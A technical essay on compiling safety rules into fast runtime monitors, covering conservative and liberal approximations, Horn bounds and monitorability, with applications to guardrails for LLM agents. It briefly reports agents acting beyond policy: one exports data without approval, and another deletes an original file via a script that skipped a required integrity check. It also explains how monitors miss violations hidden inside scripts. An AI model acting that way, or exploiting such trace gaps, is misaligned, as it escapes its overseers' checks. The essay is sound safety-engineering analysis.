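# Compiling Safety Rules into Fast Runtime Checks: Conservative and Liberal Approximations

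## What a monitor checks, and the two ways it can be wrong

A runtime monitor is a program that watches a running system and approves, refuses or flags what it does. Examples include a network filter that drops hostile packets and a guardrail around an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions such as sending mail, moving money or deleting files. A monitor often has to decide quickly because the packet or action is held up until it does, and the rule it enforces may be too complex to evaluate in that time. The rule may also depend on facts the monitor can't observe, or be written only in English. One remedy is to translate the rule beforehand into a simpler one that a machine can check quickly. The simpler rule will sometimes be wrong, but with care its designers can choose whether it errs only by blocking harmless actions or only by allowing harmful ones.

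### A rule about deleting files

An agent might be allowed to delete a file only after someone has approved that file's deletion. The monitor receives a trace, which is the sequence of events as they happen, such as "read a, approve a, delete a". *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines a specification by the set of traces it allows. For the file rule, that set includes "approve a, delete a" but not "approve a, delete b".

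Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, write almost the same rule as a formula:

□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ♦ approved(a))

The square means "always" and the diamond means "at some earlier point", so the formula requires an approval somewhere before every destructive action. One of the replayed agent runs has four steps: a database search, a read, a confirmation and a deletion. The software drops the first two as irrelevant, finds the confirmation before the deletion, and raises no alarm. In another run, the agent exports data with no approval anywhere in the log, and a similar rule for exports raises an alarm.

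The file rule is a safety property, meaning that every violation can be detected after finitely many steps. Once the agent has deleted an unapproved file, nothing later in the trace can undo the violation. "Every deletion eventually gets a log entry" is not a safety property, because after any finite number of steps the entry may still come.

Compilation turns a specification, once and before use, into a form that is quick to check. The file rule is easy to compile. The monitor keeps a list of approved files, adds to it at each approval, and looks the file up at each deletion. This check is exact and doesn't require rereading the trace. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2011) describes compilation in general as moving as much of the computation as possible into an off-line phase, so that the time it takes is spread over the many fast queries that follow.

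### Where the difficulty comes from

Many rules need no compilation. If a rule is a formula of propositional logic, built from yes-or-no facts with "and", "or" and "not", and the monitor has the value of every fact, it can evaluate the rule in one pass over the formula. An example is "Delete only if the file has approval and lies outside the protected folder". The evaluation time grows in proportion to the length of the formula.

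When a monitor lacks some of the facts, it has to establish whether the action is permissible however the unknowns turn out, and thirty unknown facts can turn out in about a billion ways. Clever procedures avoid listing them all, but no known method is fast on every formula. *Knowledge Compilation and Theory Approximation* (Kautz and Selman, 1996) starts from the contrast between arbitrary sets of clauses, where deciding what follows is intractable, and a restricted kind, Horn clauses, where it takes time proportional to the length of the clauses and the question. Darwiche and Marquis cite a classical result that no scheme can translate every propositional formula exactly into a reasonably small structure that answers all such questions quickly, unless some complexity classes collapse in a way that theorists consider very unlikely. That result is the main reason for settling for approximations.

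Some facts are missing from the trace, and no computation can recover them. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a case from its own monitor for language-model agents. The policy required an integrity check between writing an archive and deleting the original file. The agent ran a script that did both without the check, and the monitor missed the violation because steps inside the script didn't appear in the trace. What a monitor can check also depends on how the agent's tools report events. *Tether* (2026) gives an example policy that forbids uploading a file that was copied from a list of servers and has not been rewritten since. The policy can state this directly if the agent has separate tools for copying and writing, but a general command-line tool reports each event as a string of text, so the policy can only approximate the same intent.

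A monitor must also account for future consequences. Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a car heading for a cliff. A monitor that acts only a metre before the edge is too late; the car has to slow down while everything still looks normal. The check must therefore rule out every state from which the car can no longer avoid the fall, and finding those states means searching through what the environment might do. Even without a physical environment, looking ahead can be computationally hard. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019) points out that a monitor that always gives its verdict at the earliest justified moment is at least as hard to build as a test of whether a formula can be satisfied. This is because, before the first event, deciding whether the trace is already bound to violate the rule means deciding whether any trace satisfies it.

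Long histories cause a milder problem, because a monitor that reread the whole trace at each event would slow down as the trace grew. Compiled monitors instead keep a running summary, such as the list of approved files. The summary can become large, and many real rules add time limits to it. In the incident-response example of *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), a destructive repair needs a recent approval, so the monitor must also store the age of each approval. After compilation, the checks are fast. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports running times in the microsecond range for monitors of this type, excluding language model and network time.

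Vague language is the hardest of these to deal with, because it leaves no exact set of allowed traces to compile from. Li and colleagues have a language model draft formal rules from written ones. One written rule restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the draft left out the word "bulk", so the monitor raised an alarm when the agent moved a single appointment. Even a rigorous formal check can't correct such translation errors. The translation takes 4.05 seconds per run on average, compared with 0.27 seconds for the formal check that follows. Operators can store the translation and reuse it, so the time matters less than the errors.

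### Erring in a known direction

Let A be the set of traces that the specification allows. A conservative approximation is a compiled form that accepts a smaller set C, and a liberal approximation is one that accepts a larger set L:

C ⊆ A ⊆ L

A conservative form never misses a violation, because everything in C is allowed. Its only possible error is a false refusal, which happens when it blocks something that lies in A but outside C. A liberal form never makes a false refusal, because everything outside L is forbidden, but it can miss a violation by permitting something that lies in L but outside A.

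Both forms are easy to build for the file rule. If memory is limited, a conservative monitor can keep only the last ten approvals and accept a deletion only if the file is among them. A liberal monitor needs a single bit that records whether anyone has approved anything yet, and it refuses a deletion only if no one has.

| Trace | Specification | Conservative form | Liberal form |
|---|---|---|---|
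| approve a, delete a | allowed | accepts | accepts |
| approve a, approve ten other files, delete a | allowed | refuses (false refusal) | accepts |
| approve a, delete b | forbidden | refuses | accepts (missed violation) |
| delete a | forbidden | refuses | refuses |

When the two forms agree, their answer is certain to be right. The second and third traces are undecided because the liberal form accepts both and the conservative form rejects both. One of these traces is harmless and the other is a violation, but the two compiled forms do not distinguish them.

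The terms in the literature are easy to misread. Kautz and Selman warn that "lower bound" does not mean "logically weaker". The lower bound admits fewer possibilities, so it is the stronger statement and, for a monitor, the stricter rule. Papers that describe the forbidden set, as work on attack detection usually does, cause more confusion. Enlarging the forbidden set shrinks the allowed one, so a conservative filter over-approximates the attacks and under-approximates the allowed traffic. A similar reversal happens with models of the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues compute their monitor from an abstraction, a simplified model that should include everything the real environment can do. Over-approximating the environment makes the monitor conservative, because the extra possibilities add ways for an action to end badly and fewer actions count as safe.

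### Two meanings of "sound"

Researchers generally call a check sound if it errs in only one direction, but they do not all mean the same direction. According to Smaragdakis (2016), in *From Soundiness to Soundness*, they all define an analysis as sound if whatever it claims is true, but disagree about what it claims. A tool that certifies programs as free of errors is sound if it certifies no faulty program, while a tool that reports bugs is sound if every bug it reports is real. Smaragdakis sums up the relation between these opposite guarantees as "a sound verifier is a complete bug finder".

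The meaning of "soundness" depends on the field. Xie, Naik and colleagues use it to mean the ability to detect all errors of a given class in *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*. Two engineers from the software company AdaCore use the word the same way in *What's the Difference Between Sound and Unsound Static Analysis?* (*Electronic Design*, 2018), and warn that other people call a tool sound when every bug it reports is real.

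It helps to say which of a monitor's verdicts a soundness guarantee covers. A monitor is *sound for approvals* if everything it approves is allowed. This is the usual meaning of soundness in program analysis and in shielding, where a monitor restricts what a learning agent may do. Conservative forms are sound in this sense, and an incomplete one refuses some allowed behaviour. A monitor is *sound for alarms* if everything it flags is a real violation. Liberal forms are sound in this sense, and an incomplete one misses some violations. A buyer told only that a monitor is "sound but incomplete" therefore can't tell whether it catches every violation or often misses them.

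In runtime verification, the field that studies monitors for formal rules, the requirements are stricter. In *An Operational Guide to Monitorability*, Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019) call a monitor sound if every trace it accepts satisfies the property and every trace it rejects violates it. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026) extends this definition to rules about time. A sound monitor may give no verdict on some traces. Only trivial properties have a sound monitor that accepts all satisfying traces and rejects all violating ones, so Aceto and colleagues define two kinds of completeness, one for satisfying traces and one for violating traces.

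Their verdicts are also final, unlike a guardrail's approvals. They accept a trace only when no continuation can break the rule. They can never accept a trace under the file rule, because the next event could always be an unapproved deletion. A guardrail's approval of a deletion means only that the trace has followed the rule up to and including that step.

Both kinds of soundness are relative to a model, and the model can be wrong. Smaragdakis maintains that no practical whole-program analysis is sound for a full programming language; the proofs cover a restricted language without its most dynamic features. Similarly, an agent monitor's soundness depends on a complete trace. Li and colleagues assume a collector that records every relevant tool call, and the archive script got past the monitor at the point where that record stopped.

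### Weighing one error against the other

Which error to prefer depends on what each costs. Xie and colleagues add the computing time and the hours that people spend on spurious warnings, and expect users to pay for a guarantee against missed errors mainly where a single one could be catastrophic. For one decision the trade-off has an exact form. Let p be the probability that an action is a violation, C_r the cost of a false refusal and C_m the cost of a missed violation. Refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_r, and allowing has an expected cost of p × C_m. Refusing is cheaper when

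p > C_r / (C_r + C_m)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is one half. If a missed violation is 99 times as bad as a false refusal, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. The monitor should then refuse an action that has a 2% chance of being a violation, even though it is harmless 98 times in 100, because the expected loss is 1.98 C_r if the action is allowed and 0.98 C_r if it is refused. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of a bank that rationally declines a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

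Elkan also shows how easily people get the costs wrong. The cost table for a widely used loan dataset listed 5 for lending to a defaulter, 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one. But the bank's cash position after a refusal is the same either way. The 1 is forgone profit and the 5 is lost money, so they have different baselines. For a monitor, C_r should be the extra cost of refusing an allowed action compared with letting it through, and C_m the extra cost of letting a violation through compared with stopping it.

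The probability is the other weak point. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tests the cost rule on models whose decisions either take effect automatically or go to review, counting a wrong automatic action as ten times as bad as a review. For a model whose stated probabilities matched its real error rate, the theoretical threshold gave a loss of 0.248 per item, close to the 0.234 from a threshold fitted to a calibration sample. For a badly calibrated model, the theoretical threshold gave a loss of 0.99, and a standard correction of the model's probabilities reduced it only to 0.79.

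A language model's probability estimates can also change when the prompt says how bad each kind of error is. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) asked four models to estimate the chance that a software patch would fail. When the prompt made accepting a bad patch ten times as bad as rejecting a good one, and gave the matching threshold of 9.1%, the estimates moved by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average, though the patch and the evidence stayed the same. The models' decisions under that prompt were worse than rejecting every patch. Applying the threshold in ordinary code, to estimates made under a prompt that treated both errors as equally bad, reduced the losses for all four models. But because the threshold was strict and the estimates were weak, this method accepted at most 2.25% of the patches.

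Published error rates are not enough to decide whether to block flagged runs, because they leave out how common violations are. On their main test set, Li and colleagues' monitor caught 69 of 72 violating runs and flagged 8 of 80 harmless ones. Their summary measure averages the two error rates, which treats the errors as equally serious. Suppose instead that a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, and that one run in a thousand contains a violation. A flagged run then has about a 0.95% chance of being a real violation, just under the 1% needed to justify blocking, so blocking every flagged run would do slightly more harm than having no monitor. If one run in a hundred contains a violation, the chance is nearly 9% and blocking is clearly right. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, would require each rule's specification to state in advance how it balances the two errors.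 It puts hard prohibitions on the conservative side, and sets the balance for rules that call in a person according to how many cases the operators can handle before they stop paying attention.

### Sending the hard cases to a slower check

A monitor need not live with the errors of its compiled form if a more accurate procedure is available and there is time to run it. Kautz and Selman propose this for logical questions: try the two bounds first, and go back to the original theory only if neither gives an answer. The final answers are then exactly those of the original theory. If every case goes through the fast check and a share u of them goes on to the slow one, the average time per case is

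t_fast + u × t_slow

Suppose a fast check takes one millisecond and passes the 5% of cases it can't decide to a slow check that takes one second. The average time per case is then 51 milliseconds. Making the fast check ten times faster would save less than one millisecond, while halving the share of undecided cases would save 25. The tightness of the approximation therefore usually matters more than its speed.

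The compiled form determines which cases need a second check. With a conservative form, only refusals need one, because its approvals are already certain. With a liberal form alone, everything it accepts needs one, which is nearly every case in a system that mostly behaves well. Running both forms leaves only the cases that the conservative form refuses and the liberal form accepts.

The formula gives an average time, but a time limit applies to each case. An undecided case takes t_fast + t_slow, and an attacker who can produce such cases at will can push u towards one. Kautz and Selman allow the system to answer "don't know" when the slow procedure would take too long, and suggest that a robot might then use its sensors to find out. But a monitor with an action waiting must allow or refuse it at the deadline. If it refuses all undecided cases, it behaves exactly like the conservative form,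 and if it allows them, it behaves like the liberal one.

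## Logical theories bounded from both sides: Kautz and Selman's Horn approximations

Kautz and Selman compile a logical theory, a set of statements about yes-or-no facts, into two sets of Horn clauses, one conservative and one liberal. A monitor that lacks some of the facts can then query both, for example to find out whether an action needs approval.

### Entailment and Horn clauses

A literal is a fact or its negation, such as a or ¬a. A clause joins literals with "or", and a theory is a set of clauses that must all hold. The clause ¬a ∨ c means "if a, then c", because it is false only when a is true and c is false. An assignment makes each fact true or false. A theory entails a statement if the statement is true in every assignment that satisfies the theory.

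A Horn clause has at most one literal without a negation sign. "If a and b, then c" is a Horn clause because it is equivalent to ¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c. "Not both a and b" is also a Horn clause. "a or b" is not a Horn clause, and no set of Horn clauses is equivalent to it.

To test whether a Horn theory entails a clause, a program adds the clause's negation to the theory and looks for a contradiction. Suppose the theory contains "if a, then c" and "if c, then d", and the query is "if a, then d". The negation of the query is a ∧ ¬d. The program derives c from a, then d from c. Since d contradicts ¬d, the theory entails the query. At each step, the program finds a clause with only one literal left, makes that literal true, and removes its opposite from all other clauses.

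If the program runs out of such steps without finding a contradiction, there is none. Baier (2011) explains in *Theory Compilation and Theory Approximation* that the program can satisfy the remaining clauses by making all the other facts false. Each of these clauses has at least two literals, and at most one is not negated, so at least one is negated. The program never has to guess, and it strikes out each literal at most once, so its running time grows linearly with the length of the theory and the query. A clause such as a ∨ b has no negated literal, so making everything false no longer works. The program then has to try a and then b, and every further choice of this kind can double the work.

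### Two bounds on an approval rule

Kautz and Selman's first example is this theory:

(¬a ∨ c) ∧ (¬b ∨ c) ∧ (a ∨ b)

Let a mean that an action deletes a file, b that it exports data, and c that it needs approval. Deletions and exports each need approval, and the monitor can determine that the action does at least one of the two, but not which.

A Horn lower bound is a Horn theory whose satisfying assignments all satisfy the original theory. It is a greatest lower bound (GLB) if no other Horn lower bound admits all the same assignments and more. A Horn upper bound is a Horn theory that admits every assignment the original admits, and the least upper bound (LUB) is the one that admits the fewest. The approval theory has two GLBs, a ∧ c and b ∧ c, and its LUB is c.

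*Horn Approximations of Empirical Data* (Kautz, Kearns and Selman, 1994) describes exactly which assignments the LUB adds. The intersection of two assignments makes a fact true only if both of them do. A theory has an exact Horn equivalent if and only if the intersection of any two satisfying assignments also satisfies it. The LUB admits the original satisfying assignments plus all the missing intersections. For example, the approval theory allows an action that only deletes and an action that only exports, both needing approval. Their intersection is an action that does neither but still needs approval, which the LUB admits even though the original theory rules it out.

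The query procedure uses both bounds:

1. If the LUB entails the query, answer "yes".
2. If the GLB does not entail the query, answer "no".
3. Otherwise answer "don't know", or run a fallback check on the original theory.

A "yes" is correct because every assignment that satisfies the original theory also satisfies the LUB, so a query that is true in all the LUB's assignments is true in all the original's. A "no" is correct because some assignment satisfies the GLB but makes the query false, and that assignment also satisfies the original. Both answers remain correct with looser bounds, but more queries are left undecided.

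| Query | Correct answer | Answer with GLB a ∧ c | Answer with GLB b ∧ c |
|---|---|---|---|
| c (needs approval?) | yes | yes | yes |
| a (certainly deletes?) | no | don't know | no |
| b (certainly exports?) | no | no | don't know |
| a ∨ b (does either?) | yes | don't know | don't know |

The query "a?" might matter if deletions need a backup first. The correct answer is "no", because the action might export without deleting. The GLB b ∧ c gives this answer, since it does not entail a. The GLB a ∧ c does entail a, so it cannot answer the query, and the monitor has to run the fallback check or make the backup anyway.

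Either bound can be the conservative one, depending on how the monitor uses the theory. If the theory lists conditions that an action must meet, and the monitor knows all the facts, it checks whether the actual assignment satisfies a bound, and the lower bound is conservative. If the theory holds background knowledge, and the monitor approves an action only when the theory entails that the action is allowed, the upper bound is conservative. The upper bound is the weaker theory and entails fewer statements, so the monitor approves fewer actions, all of them correctly. A lower bound would entail statements that the original theory does not, so the monitor would approve some actions without justification.

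A theory holds exactly when at least one of its GLBs holds, so a program could get every answer right by checking all of them. But a theory can have exponentially many GLBs, and picking a good one is difficult. *Incremental Recompilation of Knowledge* (Gogic, Papadimitriou and Sideri) cites a proof that finding the GLB with the most satisfying assignments is NP-hard, or at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Even coming within a constant factor of the best is NP-hard. *Information loss in knowledge compilation* (Schachte, Søndergaard and colleagues, 2010) repeats an example by Zanuttini in which, for 23 facts, one GLB admits a single assignment and another admits more than a million.

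### Computing the bounds

No general method can compute these bounds quickly unless every problem in NP has a fast solution. Each best bound is contradictory exactly when the original theory is, and contradictions in a Horn theory are quick to find. A fast compiler could therefore be used to test any theory for contradictions quickly.

Kautz and Selman's method for finding a GLB strengthens each non-Horn clause by removing all but one of its unnegated literals, so a ∨ b becomes either a or b. Each combination of these choices gives a Horn lower bound, and every GLB is equivalent to one of the combinations. The algorithm goes through them in a fixed order and replaces its current best whenever the current best entails the new candidate. For the theory (a ∨ b) ∧ (¬a ∨ b), the first candidate is equivalent to a ∧ b and the second to b. The second allows everything the first does and more, so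 it replaces the first.

In the approval theory, neither a ∧ c nor b ∧ c entails the other. The algorithm keeps whichever comes first, so the order of literals in a clause can determine whether the monitor can answer the query "a?". Each non-Horn clause of this kind doubles the number of candidates, while Horn clauses leave it unchanged. The resulting bound is never longer than the original theory.

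Computing the LUB requires a different method, resolution. From a ∨ b and ¬a ∨ c, we can derive b ∨ c, because b or c must hold whether a is true or false. The algorithm repeatedly resolves pairs of clauses, deletes any clause that a shorter one makes redundant, and returns the remaining Horn clauses. In the approval theory, it derives b ∨ c in this way, then resolves it with ¬b ∨ c to get c. This makes both approval clauses redundant, and the LUB is c.

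At least one clause in each pair must be non-Horn. Resolving two Horn clauses adds nothing that the fast query procedure can't derive, and even a purely Horn theory can produce exponentially many such results.

Operators can stop either algorithm early and use its current bound. This leaves more cases undecided but produces no wrong answers. Every candidate for the GLB is a valid lower bound, and every clause that resolution derives follows from the theory, so the Horn clauses always form a valid upper bound. For example, before its first step, the LUB algorithm's bound for the approval theory is (¬a ∨ c) ∧ (¬b ∨ c). This does not entail c, so a monitor that used it would leave "does this need approval?" undecided.

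### The experiment on random theories

Kautz and Selman tested the method on 40 random theories with 75, 100, 150 or 200 facts and three literals per clause. They used about 4.3 clauses per fact, a ratio at which random theories are especially hard to reason with. They replaced full Horn bounds with looser unit bounds, which are lists of single literals that must all be true, and whose success rate has an exact formula.

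A list of literals entails "x or y" only if it contains x or y. If the list has k literals and the theory has n facts, the chance that it entails a random two-literal query is

k/n − k(k − 1) / (4n(n − 1))

At 200 facts, the median upper bound had 132 literals and the median lower bound had 188. By the formula, the upper bound answers "yes" to about 55% of two-literal queries and the lower bound answers "no" to another 28%, so together they settle 83%. For three-literal queries, they settle 85%.

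Kautz and Selman then timed 1,000 queries per theory, sending those the bounds couldn't decide to tableau, one of the fastest theorem provers of the time. On the largest theories, 1,000 two-literal queries took an average total of 55 seconds with the bounds and 12,962 seconds with the prover alone. Computing the bounds took about 65 minutes, which brought the first total to 3,955 seconds. The time saved made up for the compilation time after about 300 queries. On the smallest theories, computing the bounds took about six minutes, but the queries were easier even without them, so it took about 1,700 queries to make up the time.

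The time saved at 200 facts is much greater than one would expect from the 83% of queries decided. If the undecided 17% had been of average difficulty, the prover would have needed about 2,200 seconds for them alone. The table shows the same calculation for each size, with all times in seconds per 1,000 two-literal queries.

| Facts | Undecided | Prover alone | Expected for undecided queries | Measured with bounds |
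|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 15% | 258 | 39 | 51 |
| 100 | 24% | 368 | 88 | 54 |
| 150 | 34% | 1,286 | 437 | 61 |
| 200 | 17% | 12,962 | about 2,200 | 55 |

At 75 facts, the undecided queries could have been of average difficulty. At 200 facts, they can have taken the prover at most a third of a second each, while the average query took it 13 seconds. Kautz and Selman conclude that the bounds answer more than just the easy queries, and the gap suggests that they answered most of the hard ones. But part of the gap may be an artefact, because the undecided shares are based on median bound sizes, while the times are averages. A few theories with tight bounds and very slow queries could account for much of the average time.

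Estimating a monitor's delay with the average-time formula requires setting t_slow to the slow check's time on undecided cases, since only those reach it. Here the average over all queries would have overestimated t_slow about fortyfold. In another application the undecided cases could be the slowest, and the average over all queries would then underestimate it.

Approximation may not have been necessary for many of these theories. Schrag (1996), in *Compilation for Critically Constrained Knowledge Bases*, first tries to compile a random theory exactly and computes unit bounds only if that attempt reaches a resource limit. This approach handled all the hard random theories in the study, with about a tenth of the computation needed to find unit bounds by brute force.

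### When the upper bound grows too long

The LUB can be far longer than the theory it approximates. Kautz and Selman's example has four rules about academics:

- A computer scientist who is also a philosopher and a psychologist is a cognitive scientist.
- Anyone who reads McCarthy is a computer scientist or a cognitive scientist.
- Anyone who reads Dennett is a philosopher or a cognitive scientist.
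- Anyone who reads Kosslyn is a psychologist or a cognitive scientist.

If a computer scientist who reads Dennett and Kosslyn were not a cognitive scientist, the reading habits would imply that they were also a philosopher and a psychologist, and the first rule would then make them a cognitive scientist. So the theory entails the Horn clause "a computer scientist who reads Dennett and Kosslyn is a cognitive scientist". The same argument works for every way of choosing either the profession or the reading habit from each of the three fields, which gives 2³ = 8 clauses, and the LUB needs all eight. With twenty fields it needs more than a million, and Kautz and Selman prove that no shorter set of clauses is equivalent.

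New symbols solve the problem in this case. A "computer science buff" is anyone who is a computer scientist or reads McCarthy, and philosophy and psychology buffs are defined the same way. The LUB then needs two short clauses per field, plus one for the rule that a person who is all three kinds of buff is a cognitive scientist. For twenty fields, the total is 41 clauses.

Listing assignments instead of clauses can also save space. Kautz and colleagues store only the characteristic assignments of a Horn theory, those that are not intersections of others. They describe a theory that needs 2ⁿ clauses but has only on the order of n² characteristic assignments, and queries on this list still take polynomial time. For other theories, the list can be much longer than the clauses. With rules such as "not both a and b" and "not both c and d", it doubles in length with each added pair. The lists are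 also hard to combine, which an operator would do to enforce two sets of rules together. Gogic and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can combine two such lists unless P = NP.

As with exact compilation, no method works for every theory unless NP is contained in non-uniform P, the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve, with a separate circuit for each input length. Theorists think this is very unlikely. The theorem holds for every data structure, including circuits, even with unlimited compilation time.

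The proof builds one theory that contains every possible three-literal clause over n facts, each with its own switch. For the clause x ∨ y ∨ z with switch s, the theory contains x ∨ y ∨ z ∨ ¬s, so the clause has to hold only if s is on. The theory is fairly short, with on the order of n³ clauses. To test whether a set of three-literal clauses is contradictory, a program checks whether the theory entails that at least one of those clauses' switches is off. That query contains only negated literals, so it is a Horn clause, and the LUB entails the same Horn clauses as the original theory. A small, fast form of this one LUB would therefore solve every satisfiability problem with three-literal clauses over n facts, and satisfiability for such clauses is as hard as any problem in NP.

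In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that this satisfiability problem takes time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0. The results above still stand because they rest on other assumptions or on none, but it is no longer correct to say that general entailment needs exponential time. The new algorithm's running time, given in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), still grows faster than any polynomial. The algorithm makes no practical difference to the case for compiling. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 facts and clauses, which includes anything that could fit in a computer's memory.

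When the LUB is too long, a monitor has to use a weaker upper bound. Kautz and Selman suggest stopping the algorithm early or limiting the number of literals per clause. Either choice leaves more queries undecided.

Some rules quantify over objects, such as "every deleted file must have approval". If the set of files is finite and fixed, operators can write out the rule for each file and compile the result as before. Without that restriction, a Horn GLB always exists and is short, but some sets of rules have no finite Horn LUB.

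### Updating the bounds when rules change

Compilation takes long enough that operators will want to avoid repeating it for every new rule. If the new rule is a Horn clause, they can add it to both bounds, and the results will still bound the new theory, though perhaps loosely. If they delete a rule, the old lower bound remains valid because the theory now admits more assignments, but the old upper bound may exclude some of the newly admitted ones, so they need to recompute it.

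Gogic and colleagues consider new rules that contradict the old theory. They update each bound by changing as few facts as possible, then approximate the result again, from above for the upper bound and from below for the lower one. Suppose both bounds contain "the agent may export data" and "the agent may delete files", and a new rule forbids having both permissions. The smallest change withdraws exactly one of them, but Horn clauses cannot express "exactly one". The new upper bound therefore contains only the rule against having both. The new lower bound keeps one permission and withdraws the other, and either choice is valid.

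This takes linear time when the new rule is a single Horn clause. For several clauses at once, finding the smallest change can be NP-hard. The bounds also loosen with repeated updates, and Gogic and colleagues leave measuring how quickly to future experiments.

More seriously for a monitor, the two bounds can contradict each other after an update. In one of their examples, the lower bound is y ∧ z, and the upper bound requires only that y and z have the same value. The update says that x and y are both false. This contradicts the lower bound, so updating it removes y but keeps z. The update is consistent with the upper bound, which now forces z to be false because y is. The answer to the query "is z false?" therefore depends on which bound the program checks first. Winslett's definition of the smallest change prevents this, but Gogic and colleagues did not find an efficient algorithm for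 it. Until someone does, a monitor that needs a guarantee would have to recompile from the original rules after a contradictory update.

### How much the bounds lose

Random theories were a favourable test because many had few satisfying assignments, and a small set of assignments is easy to approximate. Schachte and colleagues generated 100 hard random theories with 24 facts each, and 75 of them had fewer than three satisfying assignments. Kautz and Selman's larger theories were also tightly constrained, with the median 200-fact theory determining the values of 132 facts.

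Schachte and colleagues therefore also tested structured problems, such as sudoku grids and map colouring. They took the queries that each theory entails and counted how many its upper bound fails to entail. A monitor that approves only what it can derive, with no fallback check, would wrongly refuse each of these. With three-literal queries, the Horn bound missed none for a map of seven US states, 4.2% for a puzzle of placing five queens on a chessboard, and 8.5% for a problem about number series.

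Schachte and colleagues ran the same test on clauses with at most one negated literal, the mirror image of Horn clauses. On random theories this class did about as well as Horn, but on the same three structured problems it missed 100%, 81.6% and 77.7% of the queries. They suggest that people tend to write rules with a single conclusion, which favours the Horn form. In the map problem, the mirror-image bound wrongly admitted only about 2% of all possible assignments, yet it missed every three-literal query. The number of extra assignments is therefore a poor guide to how often a monitor will be wrong.

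Together, the upper bounds for the two classes settle every query of up to three literals without a lower bound. Each bound is exact for queries in its own class, and a clause of up to three literals always belongs to at least one class because it has at most one unnegated literal or at most one negated literal. With six-literal queries, the pair missed at most 2.3% on any structured problem. However, this approach requires a second upper bound, which can also be exponentially long.

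The way a rule is encoded can determine whether its compilation is exact or useless. Suppose that at most one of ten safeguards may be off. If the facts have the form "safeguard i is on", the rule becomes a set of clauses requiring at least one safeguard in each pair to be on, and none of these clauses is Horn. The rule allows only 11 assignments, but its Horn LUB admits all 1,024 possible ones. If the facts instead have the form "safeguard i is off", each clause becomes "not both off", which is already Horn, so the rule needs no approximation. *Algorithms for Propositional KB Approximation* (Boufkhad, 1998) gives methods for finding lower bounds that become Horn after such a switch. However, the switch has to apply to a fact everywhere it occurs, so it may make clauses non-Horn in other rules that mention the same safeguards.

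## A temporal rule that no monitor can fully decide

When the Horn bounds leave a query undecided, a slower check of the original theory can still settle it. Some rules about time have no such fallback check, because the answer depends on events that haven't happened yet. Aceto and colleagues use a short example. A system reports three kinds of event, failure (f), success (s) and recovery (r), and its operators want failure never to occur and success to occur eventually:

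(G ¬f) ∧ (F s)

Like the square in the file rule, G (for "globally") means that what follows it holds now and at every later point. F (for "finally") means that what follows it holds now or at some later point. Both belong to linear temporal logic (LTL), a standard language for rules about sequences of events.

### Which traces settle the rule

A monitor can safely raise an alarm as soon as a failure occurs, as in "r, s, f", because no later event can remove it. But no finite trace proves that a run satisfies the rule. Even after "r, s", where the system has succeeded without failing, the next event could be a failure, and the same is true of any longer trace without a failure.

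A monitor cannot detect some violations either. If the system keeps recovering without ever succeeding, it breaks the rule, but the next event could always be a success, so the monitor never raises an alarm.

### Why only trivial rules have a perfect monitor

Aceto and colleagues call a monitor sound if its verdicts are always right. Every verdict is final, and the monitor must reach it after finitely many events. Let P be the set of traces that satisfy the rule. A monitor is satisfaction-complete if it accepts every trace in P, and violation-complete if it rejects every trace outside P.

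Only trivial rules, which either every trace or no trace satisfies, have a monitor that is sound, satisfaction-complete and violation-complete. Let P be the set of traces that satisfy the rule. Before the first event, the monitor has seen only the empty trace. If the empty trace is in P, a satisfaction-complete monitor must accept it. That verdict is final, so the monitor accepts every trace, and because it is sound, every trace is in P. If the empty trace is not in P, a violation-complete monitor must reject it, and by the same argument no trace is in P.

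This proof treats the empty trace as a possible complete run, so it assumes that the system may stop at any time. In *Adventures in Monitorability*, Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019) show that some non-trivial rules have perfect monitors if every run goes on forever. For example, a monitor can then decide "the first event is not a failure" after one event. If the system may stop before its first event, the empty trace satisfies this rule, but the monitor can't accept the empty trace because a failure may follow.

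Even on an endless run, a monitor may never reach a verdict on the failure-and-success rule. Aceto and colleagues point out that the infinite trace "s, r, r, r, …" satisfies the rule and "r, r, r, …" violates it, but no finite part of either trace is enough to establish this.

### Weaker guarantees

Because perfect monitors are so rare, Aceto and colleagues rank rules by the best guarantee a sound monitor can give for them. The table lists these guarantees from strongest to weakest, each with an example rule that allows that guarantee but no stronger one.

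| Guarantee | What the monitor can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | report every satisfaction and every violation | "anything is allowed" |
| Partially complete | report every violation, or every satisfaction | "failure never occurs"; "success eventually occurs" |
| Persistently informative | still reach a verdict on some continuation, whatever has happened so far | "failure never occurs and success eventually does" |
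| Informative | reach a verdict on at least one trace | "success comes before any failure, or recoveries never stop" |
| Sound only | avoid wrong verdicts, possibly by never giving one | "recoveries never stop" |

A rule has a violation-complete monitor exactly when it is a safety property. The rule "Every deletion eventually gets a log entry" is at the bottom of the table because no finite trace is enough to establish that it is satisfied or violated.

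Researchers disagree about which of these levels count as "monitorable". One common definition, which goes back to Pnueli and Zaks, corresponds to the persistently informative level. The failure-and-success rule is monitorable under that definition, but not under definitions that admit only safety properties.

Even under the common definition, a monitorable rule may get no verdict on many runs. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026), whose proofs were checked by computer, describes the set of infinite traces that never receive a verdict. For the failure-and-success rule, this set contains every trace without a failure. The monitor therefore gives no verdict on any run that satisfies the rule, or on runs that break it only by never succeeding. The rule still counts as monitorable because a failure could always come next.

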